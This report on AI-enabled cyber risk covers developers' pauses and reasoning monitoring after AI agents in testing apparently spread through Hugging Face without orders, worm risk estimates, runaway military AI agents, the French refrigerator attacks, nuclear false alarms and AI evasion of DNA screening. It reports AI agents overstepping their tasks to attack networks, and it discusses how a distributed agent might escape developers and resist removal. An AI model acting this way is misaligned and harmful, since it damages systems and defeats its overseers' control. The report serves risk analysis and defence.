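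The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a more cynical view, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. This is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had detected the attack, reported it to the police and made it public before OpenAI discovered its role.

### Pauses and security changes

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It also began separating risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal networks.

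OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever one at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute limit would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face, but it would be too slow against agents like the PaperCut attacker's, which took over one network in five minutes. OpenAI eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases. It is also training models to stop and report a task that seems impossible, which is the situation most of the July agents faced.

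Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this as a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

AISI now expects its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. However, testers who deny a model the tools a real attacker would have may underestimate what it can do, and developers rely on test results to decide how much protection a model needs.

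None of these measures shows that developers have removed the cause of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither task, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

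## Self-spreading attacks on critical infrastructure

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Neither used AI, but they are the best evidence of what a self-spreading attack can do. Researchers have used them to estimate the damage from worms that attackers might build with AI.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

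WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It reached about 150 countries and disrupted many British hospitals. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got a reply. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it, and this accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours.

NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, damaged data beyond recovery. Its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it also crippled multinational companies that did business there, such as the shipping line Maersk. It had no comparable kill switch, but its reach was limited because it spread mostly inside networks it had already entered, not across the open internet.

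Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion in the worst case. Even that would have been only about a thousandth of annual world economic output.

### What an attacker needs to build a worm

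Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would still be willing to release a damaging worm but lack the ability.

To build one, an attacker has to find a flaw in widely used software and write an exploit for it. The attacker then adds code that copies the worm to other machines and a payload, the part that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. Halstead and Righetti think the exploit is the main obstacle, because it must meet four conditions:

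1. It works without the victim clicking on anything.
2. It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
3. It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.
4. It works on more than 10 million systems.

They call this an "elite exploit". The experts they surveyed broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more. In 2017, attackers built both worms within two months of the exploits being leaked, which supports this view.

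AI could make worms much easier to build just by getting better at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the skills in which Claude Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models. Attacks on a power grid or water system usually require many more skills, because the attacker has to understand the equipment as well as get into it. So worms that wreck office computers may become common well before attacks that do lasting physical damage.

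### GovAI's estimates of frequency and damage

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI base their risk estimate on how many attackers could build such a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. They sort attackers into five classes, based on RAND's classes for the theft of model weights. Their small survey produced estimates of 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers, 100 to 1,000 organised groups such as criminal gangs, and about five of the most capable states.

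A simplified version of the calculation for one class looks like this:

chance of at least one worm in a year = 1 − (1 − w)^(n × s)

Here n is the number of hackers, s is the share who can build a worm, and w is the chance that a given capable hacker releases one that year. If there are 10,000 hackers, a quarter of them can build a worm, and w is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance that at least one worm is released is about 22%. It rises to about 92% if w is 1 in 1,000, or if w stays the same but there are 100,000 hackers, a number still within the survey's range.

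The damage per worm is at least as uncertain. At $10 billion per worm, a 22% chance means an expected loss of $2.2 billion a year. The expected loss would be $220 million a year at $1 billion per worm, and $22 billion a year at $100 billion per worm.

To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The second scenario assumed by default that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they presented both scenarios to cybersecurity experts and to "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

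In their model, expected damage from the first major worm is about $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in the second scenario. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's analysis, so the survey's agreement with the model is weaker support than if they had worked independently. The respondents also disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable the middle categories of attacker are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

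The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the second scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote, they did not think the threshold had been met, because nobody had publicly released a model of that class without strong safeguards. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that AISI tested in July 2026, was still far behind the best closed models at writing exploits.

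Respondents thought safeguards on closed models would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. They also saw some benefit in giving defenders a four-month head start, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Several doubted four months would be enough, and some pointed out that releasing the model's weights afterwards would remove much of the benefit.

### Autonomous military cyber agents

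Halstead and Righetti count only economic losses and exclude attacks that cause physical damage and worms that can rewrite themselves after release. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider a state-built AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations with no human involvement. Such a weapon might both cause physical damage and rewrite itself after release.

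They first argue that such an agent is technically feasible. When they wrote, AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to keeping hidden access to it. The main gap was a reliable planner to combine these tools and decide when to strike. This premise has since become much stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents planned and carried out an attack over several days without instructions, although they were not controlling physical equipment.

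Dubber and Lazar then argue that states will want these agents and aim them at infrastructure, because threatening to cut off power, fuel or water gives a government leverage over its rivals. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. States do attack infrastructure, but a government has good reason to avoid a weapon it can't recall, since the damage could reach its own economy and its allies. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there was no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

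They next assume that competition will push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. An agent might then escape from its developers or keep attacking after its operators want it to stop. A state might also lose control of an agent by giving it to a proxy group, or thieves might leak it, as the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's exploits in 2017. That leak shows that governments can lose their cyber weapons, though the people who used the exploits still controlled what they built with them.

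Finally, Dubber and Lazar argue that a runaway agent could copy itself across the internet, survive attempts to remove it and keep attacking infrastructure. To the possible objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for this, they respond that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without being able to adapt at all. This supports their claim about spreading better than their claim about damage, because encrypting a disk works much the same way on every Windows computer, whereas damaging a water plant requires some understanding of that plant.

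Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about catastrophe in a broad sense. Dubber and Lazar use a definition from the legal scholar Richard Posner that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. They do not try to show that a runaway agent could cause extinction or permanent collapse.

### Whether such an agent would be hard to remove

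A large AI model needs far more computing power than a worm of a few hundred kilobytes. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could split its model among many hacked machines and keep spare copies of each part. They acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth would slow the agent down, but they think states could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

By a rough calculation, an agent that divides a 2-terabyte model among 1,000 ordinary machines, with 2 gigabytes on each, would need about 14 hours to produce a plan of 1,000 tokens. The machines have to pass data along the whole chain for every token, which takes 50 seconds at 50 milliseconds per step. With 25 powerful servers instead, the same plan would take about 21 minutes, but such servers are scarcer and their owners are more likely to notice the intrusion. A smaller model would run faster but would probably be a less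 capable attacker.

The argument is more convincing about spare copies. If each of the 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of being offline, they are almost never all available at once. With three copies of each part, at least one copy of every part is available about 99.9% of the time.

Defenders do not have to find every machine, however, because the model cannot run if even one part is missing. If they removed half of the 3,000 machines at once, about an eighth of the parts would lose all three copies. They would have to act quickly because the agent, at 10 megabytes per second, could replace a lost 2-gigabyte copy from a surviving one in just over three minutes. Removing machines one at a time would therefore achieve little, and removing many together would require companies and governments in several countries to coordinate.

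Dubber and Lazar also cite several data thefts in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without prompt detection, so heavy traffic would not necessarily reveal the agent. It is therefore plausible that a distributed agent would be hard to remove completely, at least if its model is small enough to run well on hacked machines. But surviving somewhere on the internet would not necessarily let the agent reach a power station. Operators can protect equipment by disconnecting it, even if copies of the agent remain online.

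### The attack on French refrigerators

Many French shop owners disconnected equipment in this way in October 2026. On the night of 11 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and other food businesses, starting long defrost cycles that heated fridges and freezers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* reports at least 15 fires and tens of millions of euros in spoiled food. The attackers also targeted small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

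On 9 November France blamed the attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators had found traces of Farsi in the systems used for the attack, and the unit had apparently used the same systems to scout industrial equipment. A propaganda channel linked to the unit had publicised the attack on 13 October. Iran called the accusation baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

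None of the published findings describe a worm. Many of the controllers were connected directly to the internet so that contractors could monitor them remotely, which also let the attackers reach them. According to an early report in Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had identified a software vulnerability. But ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, later told the Senate that the attackers had mostly exploited exposed equipment and weak passwords (Laurence, *Cyberattaque des frigos*). ANSSI had been warning against connecting industrial systems directly to the internet since 2014.

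**Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI.** Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* reports that a technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, but an ordinary script could do that. Similar attacks also happened before AI agents were any good at hacking. Innovation Post's *L'attacco ai frigoriferi dei supermercati e i requisiti dell'iper ammortamento* lists attacks in 2022 on 16 Russian supermarkets and 40 Israeli shops that used one of the same controllers.

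There is some indirect evidence that Iranian hackers have used AI. Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm responded to an attack on an Israeli food plant in May 2026, thinks AI helped the attackers, because they tried so many configurations in so little time. In December, ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reported possible links between the tools of the group blamed for the French attack and servers running Claude. It added that nobody had shown that Claude was used in the attacks.

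After the French attack, the industrial security firm Claroty tested whether AI could help someone break into such a controller. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained full control of a Danfoss controller in Claroty's laboratory in 28 minutes, for about $6. The researchers gave the model the controller's software, references to flaws Claroty had already documented, and analysis tools. When it went wrong on one flaw, they redirected it and gave it another tool.

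The test shows that AI can quickly turn published research into a working attack on unfamiliar industrial equipment, but not that it could have found the flaws or carried out the French attack alone. The attackers may not have needed such help, since weak passwords seem to have been enough.

Recovery was quick where the equipment still worked. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes a shop in Normandy that restored its refrigeration the same day, though replacing the lost stock would take nearly a week. At the Israeli plant, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), the attackers ran the compressors until they broke, and the plant was shut down for over a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad.

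French operators also disconnected many of the Danfoss control panels that were still exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *France* reports that the number visible on the internet in France fell from 1,825 to 537 in three days, because owners disconnected them instead of patching them. In other countries the number fell by only about 17%, from 1,166 to 966. On 1 and 2 November a second wave of attacks hit shops in at least 12 European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*, which links both waves to Iran. The National Wales' *Hackers hijack supermarket fridges across Europe, sparking fires* counts at least nine countries and says nobody has identified the attackers. Operators can disconnect equipment quickly, but many do so only after an attack in their own country.

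### How one failure could lead to others

To cause more than financial loss, an attack would have to stop essential services over a large area for a long time. Power is the most obvious target because so many other services depend on it. Without electricity, water pumps and mobile phone masts stop once their backup supplies run out. Filling stations can't pump fuel, so hospitals and water companies struggle to refill their generators. Shops can't take card payments, and lorries can't deliver food. Repair crews also need fuel and working phones, so power takes longer to restore.

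The size of such a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average, r. If r is below 1, the total number of failures is:

total failures = initial failures / (1 − r)

Ten initial failures lead to 20 in total if r is 0.5, and to 100 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and failures can continue until few connected systems are left. Backup generators, separate networks and spare staff all lower r, so investing in them can reduce the total more than preventing a few of the initial failures.

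Physical damage would make recovery much slower. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year even in normal times. If an attack destroyed 500 of them and factories could supply 100 a year (both invented figures), replacing them all would take five years. The factories and their suppliers also need electricity. An attack that only wiped computers would leave the transformers, pumps and power stations intact, and operators could restart many of them much sooner.

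### What would limit the damage

Infrastructure is varied, so an attack that works in one place often fails in another. Infosecurity Magazine reports that British retailers largely escaped the refrigeration attacks because few of them use Danfoss controllers. AI could weaken this protection by making it easy to adapt an attack to each kind of equipment. Claroty's test is some evidence of that, although understanding one controller is much easier than understanding a whole power grid. Companies also weaken the protection that variety provides when they buy from the same few suppliers.

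People can run some equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and switching the equipment manually. But Dubber and Lazar warn that much existing infrastructure lacks manual controls, mainly because they cost money or operators trust their digital defences. They recommend keeping manual controls, paper records and ways to communicate without the internet. Staff also have to practise using manual controls so they don't forget how.

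Attackers depend on infrastructure too, which gives them a reason to limit the damage. A criminal gang needs working banks to collect a ransom, and most governments need foreign trade. An AI agent running on hacked machines would lose those machines if it cut off their power. This reason for restraint is weaker for an attacker who wants as much destruction as possible, and it doesn't apply to a cyber dead hand whose government has already fallen. An agent pursuing a badly chosen goal might also cause a blackout without foreseeing that its own machines would lose power.

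Past recoveries are encouraging, but they followed attacks that left most of the world able to help. The Israeli plant could order new parts because the factory abroad still worked. If many countries lost power at the same time, they would compete for the same spare parts and engineers, and few would have any to share.

### Economic loss, mass death and permanent collapse

Large economic losses are the best-supported danger. NotPetya caused such losses without AI, and Halstead and Righetti's estimates make further losses of billions of dollars a year plausible if elite exploits become easy to develop. These losses could bankrupt companies and strain governments, but a rich society can absorb them. Ten attacks that each caused the worst-case loss of $100 billion would together cost about 1% of the world's annual output.

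Mass death would require a different kind of harm, such as tens of millions of people going without clean water, food deliveries and medical care for weeks or months. No cyberattack has come close to causing this, but it could happen if attackers damaged equipment across a whole region and outside help arrived too late. The financial estimates are a poor guide to deaths, because a short failure at a water company might cost far less than NotPetya and kill more people.

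A collapse would be permanent only if it reached nearly the whole world and the survivors could never rebuild. Cyberattacks are poorly suited to causing this because they leave most buildings, farmland, books and skilled people in place. Even if a collapse killed 90% of humanity, about 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the 18th century. They might still fail to recover, because they could fight over what was left or lose important skills. But the claim that an infrastructure attack alone could be existential needs an explanation of why no group of survivors anywhere would rebuild, and neither GovAI's model nor Dubber and Lazar's argument includes one.

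An attack on infrastructure is more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by worsening another disaster, such as a pandemic. As a small example, hackers in the refrigeration attacks reached the cooling system of a major French blood bank, and employees had to act quickly to save blood samples. Strubel told the Senate that the health sector uses the same equipment to store vaccines and hazardous materials. A government that blamed a rival for mass deaths in a blackout might also retaliate with far more destructive weapons.

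## Nuclear command systems and biological safeguards

A cyberattack on a power grid would have to do enormous damage to threaten humanity's survival. A much smaller intrusion might be enough if it led a government to launch nuclear weapons, which already exist in large numbers. Intruders could also weaken the computer systems that make it harder to build a biological weapon.

### What nuclear command systems do

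A nuclear-armed government has to be able to detect an attack, decide how to respond and get orders to its forces, even while missiles are landing. Specialists call the systems that do this C3I, short for command, control, communication and intelligence. The intelligence systems include the early-warning satellites and radars that look for incoming missiles. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) thinks C3I networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere. But they rely more and more on digital technology, and technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible.

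Leaders have very little time to act on a warning of nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes American warning systems during the Cold War. Satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and an older radar network gave about 15. A third system gave only three to seven minutes if a submarine fired from near the American coast. In 1972 the joint US–Canadian command NORAD began linking its warning systems through computers at its headquarters in Colorado.

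### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to a National Security Archive posting. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

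Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow reached the live display, although nobody had launched anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Radar sites told the warning centre they detected no attack, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed one either, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

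On 3 June 1980 a different fault caused another alarm. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched. A 46-cent chip apparently failed and replaced some zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders learned that the sensors showed nothing unusual. NORAD kept the computers running to find the cause, and the error came back three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from that day, notes that some crews started their engines again.

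One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about a minute from phoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date has some support from William Odom, the aide who called Brzezinski, who described listening to that night's warning conference as "eerie".

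In both years the sensors worked, but the computers that relayed their data corrupted it. The alarms are therefore good evidence that false data can put nuclear forces on alert, but they don't show that a hacker could insert such data or that a president would act on it. A phone call to a radar site would expose a hacker who controlled only the display, just as such calls exposed the false alarm in 1979.

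How much weight officers should give a warning depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand:

chance that a warning is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the table, p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the system detects an attack, and f is the chance that it gives a false warning on a day without an attack. The system has a d of 99% and an f of 0.1%, and a second, independent system has the same rates. All the figures are invented.

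| | Calm period | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack before any warning | 1 in a million | 1% |
| After one system reports an attack | 0.1% | 91% |
| After the second system detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

In a calm period, officers can dismiss the warning almost at once. In a crisis, the same warning is probably real, and even after the second system detects nothing, there is still a 9% chance of nuclear attack, which few leaders would ignore. The Union of Concerned Scientists believes low tension helped in 1979 by making officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms could have had much worse consequences during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles.

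There was time for the six-minute check in 1979 because long-range missiles take about half an hour to arrive. If the missiles had come from a submarine close to the coast, the check could have taken all the available time. A false alarm on one side can also cause real alarm on the other, because bombers starting their engines look like preparations for war. When journalists asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, an American defence official would not rule it out.

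### Doubt about one's own weapons

A government may fear that its weapons would fail when it needed them. A rival that had disabled the command system could destroy missiles on the ground and try to shoot down the rest. Acton considers it fanciful that a "kill switch" could permanently disable a nuclear arsenal, because nuclear states have several command systems and could eventually send orders by other means, some not electronic. A cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button". But even a pause would give the attacker more time to hit missiles before launch.

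Fear of a cyberattack on nuclear forces can be dangerous even if such an attack is impossible. A government knows when its missile bases have been bombed, but it might discover a cyberattack only when a launch failed, so seeing no sign of one offers little reassurance. In a crisis, leaders who think highly of their rival's hackers could conclude that an attack is already under way. They might take an ordinary fault as confirmation, especially if the operators would rather blame hackers than their own maintenance.

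Acton also worries about the precautions governments might take in peacetime. They could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, because a hacker might use them to block an authorised launch. They could also let lower-ranking officers order a launch if those officers lost contact with the leadership. Either step would make the weapons more likely to work in a war, but also more likely to be used by mistake or without permission.

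In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders and cut their communications. If contact with the leadership ceased and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force. Although the Soviet Union feared missiles rather than cyberattack, Perimeter shows that a government worried about its command links may accept weaker human control. It is unknown whether fear of cyberattack has led any government to do the same.

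### Spying that looks like preparation for a strike

Many of the satellites, radars and communication links that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones, which Acton calls "entanglement". *Escalation through Entanglement* argues that an attack meant only to help win a conventional war could therefore look like the start of a nuclear one. For example, if the United States were fighting Russia and believed that hackers were attacking its early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia wanted to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike. American policy mentions nuclear retaliation as a possible response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems.

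Hackers who are only spying can appear to be preparing an attack, because cyber espionage and most cyberattacks both require access to the target beforehand. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the victim often cannot tell which of the two an intruder intends. Finding out what a piece of malware does can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the malware can only copy files, the intruder could use the same vulnerability to install more destructive malware.

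The same result could come about by accident. Malware intended for a conventional system might spread to a nuclear one, or a government might blame its opponent for an intrusion by a third country. The suspected government may think it has done nothing provocative and so see no reason to explain itself.

This route is plausible given how the systems work and what governments say they fear, but no publicly known nuclear crisis began with a misread intrusion. It has much less historical support than the route through false warnings.

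### What AI changes

According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants at the 2025 meeting on AI and cyber risk thought attackers had so far made only incremental use of AI. But they thought agents able to work alone for even a short time could speed up operations, lower their cost and make it harder to control escalation or identify the attacker. Since the attacks of 2026, their view that attackers' use of AI was only incremental looks dated.

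AI could help an intruder move between networks faster, making defenders less likely to remove the intruder before a second system is compromised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns more generally that AI may leave less time to respond to failures. AI doesn't directly reduce the time for checking a missile warning, because it cannot shorten the missile's flight. AI could also make a misunderstanding less likely by helping a government analyse suspicious malware in minutes instead of days.

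The number of intrusions matters most for spying. If governments no longer need a team of experts for each operation, they can break into many more of the contractors, communication networks and satellite operators that nuclear forces partly depend on. Victims will also discover more of these intrusions. A government that searches its own networks with a model like Claude Mythos Preview might find, in a week, spyware that had built up over years. In a crisis, it could easily mistake the old spyware for a new campaign. Frequent discoveries in peacetime might instead make officials less alarmed, since they would learn that most intrusions lead to nothing.

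Identifying an attacker already takes too long. France took four weeks to blame Iran for the attack on its refrigerators, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents had carried it out without orders. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese military contractor in the same way, China would have good reason to suspect the American government and could not tell whether its denial was honest.

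Governments could also create a problem by using AI in their own warning systems. A model that combined satellite and radar data into one assessment might save time, but officers who saw only that assessment would lose the independent check that worked in 1979. People also tend to trust a computer's output too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. For AI in or near nuclear systems, *Converging Risks* recommends independent review, records that auditors can check, and tests of how people use the system.

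### Why an intrusion may not lead to war

The most obvious protection is isolation from the internet. Acton quotes three experts, including a former general in Russia's missile forces, who consider Russia's nuclear command system isolated and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. Another prominent Russian scholar thinks cyber weapons could paralyse the system completely. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, but OpenAI's supposedly isolated test machines show that one forgotten connection is enough to defeat isolation. An attacker might also get around isolation by tampering with components before they are installed.

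Old equipment can be hard to hack because it has few connections and runs software that few people know, but it also breaks down. A worn-out chip caused the alarms of June 1980, and nervous operators might mistake a fault like that for an attack. Replacing old computers makes such faults less likely but may give attackers new ways in.

Several independent sensors offer better protection. If an attacker must corrupt three sensors and has a 10% chance with each, the chance of success is 0.1%. But if the data from all three passes through one computer, the attacker may need to corrupt only that computer, which could raise the chance back to 10%. Officers therefore need a way to contact the sensor sites without relying on the central display.

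Human judgement has worked every time so far. After the 1980 alarms, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more of them but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step, because people would check the data. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argues that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States adopted plans to launch while under attack instead of waiting for confirmation. A perfect record over a handful of serious alarms is also weak evidence that a system is reliable enough when one failure could be catastrophic.

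Governments have a strong reason not to fake a missile attack, since they would be the likely target of any retaliation. A third party might not fear retaliation. Acton mentions terrorists who want destruction for its own sake, though it is unclear whether they could acquire the skills. Governments have much less reason to refrain from spying on nuclear networks, because it is useful and they expect to hide it. Acton still recommends that they show restraint and agree on norms of behaviour, but a promise not to enter these networks would be hard to check and would not stop an AI agent from breaking in without orders.

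If all of these protections failed, the result could be the deadliest event in history, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because the survivors of even a large nuclear war might recover.

### Biological safeguards that depend on computers

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from companies, many of which screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous virus. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the screening process. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", and the company reviews any match. The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have issued guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in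 a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

Laboratories also use computers to record which pathogens they hold and who may handle them. If an intruder altered those records, a theft might go unnoticed. Little public research seems to exist on how well laboratories protect these records, so the size of this risk is hard to judge.

A third safeguard is keeping some biological data secret. Like a stolen AI model, a stolen file on a dangerous pathogen can be copied indefinitely, and nobody can retrieve every copy. A breach of a company's screening software is easier to recover from, since the company can repair the software and recheck its past orders.

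### The flaw in DNA screening

In October 2025, *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues on whether AI could defeat this screening. They used AI protein-design tools to generate more than 75,000 altered versions of hazardous proteins on a computer. DNA companies' screening software did not reliably recognise them, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports.

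The DNA companies' screening assumed that a dangerous sequence would resemble one already in the database. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that, although nobody had hacked the companies, the researchers handled this flaw the way security experts handle zero-day software vulnerabilities. The project began in late 2023, and the team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. It published the study only once companies around the world had adopted a patch.

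That was much longer than the 90 days that maintainers of open-source software usually get. The flaw stayed secret, as far as anyone knows, but many of the design tools were open source, so somebody else could have found it too. The PHP case shows how much harm can result when a second group is looking. Biology may be safer, since fewer people seem to be looking for such flaws. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told WBHM that his firm had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years.

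The study was a computer simulation, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it could not show that the altered versions would still be harmful. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall called testing such proteins in the laboratory an important reality check, but noted that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. A separate laboratory study, co-written by Wittmann, avoided that problem by using harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the available design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the updated software.

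### What remained after the repair

The patched software still missed a small fraction of the altered proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched software is effective against the design tools in wide use. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they are open about how the software could fail.

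The main worry is that future AI tools will design working proteins that barely resemble any known one. Comparing orders with a database would then be useless, however well companies maintained it. Software could instead try to predict what a protein does, but no such program is ready for everyday use. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case. How long screening remains useful will depend largely on whether protein design improves faster than the ability to predict what proteins do. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, though protein design will gradually make it less effective.

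False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Its staff would have to examine 1,000 harmless orders a year, perhaps for several years, before seeing a malicious one. Reviewers could become as complacent as Shulman feared nuclear officers had.

The study also created sensitive data, because its full results would show others how to repeat it. Microsoft gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that divides them into tiers by hazard. A committee checks each applicant's identity, employer and purpose, and approved researchers sign an agreement. Careful vetting keeps out people who ask for the data under false pretences, but it doesn't stop a hacker from stealing the files. A small organisation that holds dangerous data for the whole field is an attractive target.

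### Triggering a weapon and removing a barrier

A false nuclear warning could lead to catastrophe within the hour, because the weapons are ready to launch and only a few people have to decide to use them. A failure of DNA screening would lead to catastrophe only if somebody wanted a biological weapon, and that person would still have nearly all of the work to do, including turning the DNA into something that works, producing enough of it and releasing it. The proteins in Wittmann's study are also a poor guide to the worst case, because a toxin can kill the people who are exposed to it but doesn't spread from person to person as a virus can.

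Screening can therefore become much worse while the danger per attempt stays low. Suppose 5% of malicious orders get through and one in 1,000 groups with the DNA can make a working weapon. The chance of success is then 0.005% per attempt. If AI raises the share of orders that get through to 50%, the chance of success rises tenfold, but only to 0.05%. The larger worry is that AI might also help with the later steps, for instance if a group obtained a stolen model without safeguards. If one in 20 groups with the DNA could then make a working weapon, and half of orders still got through, the chance would be 2.5%.

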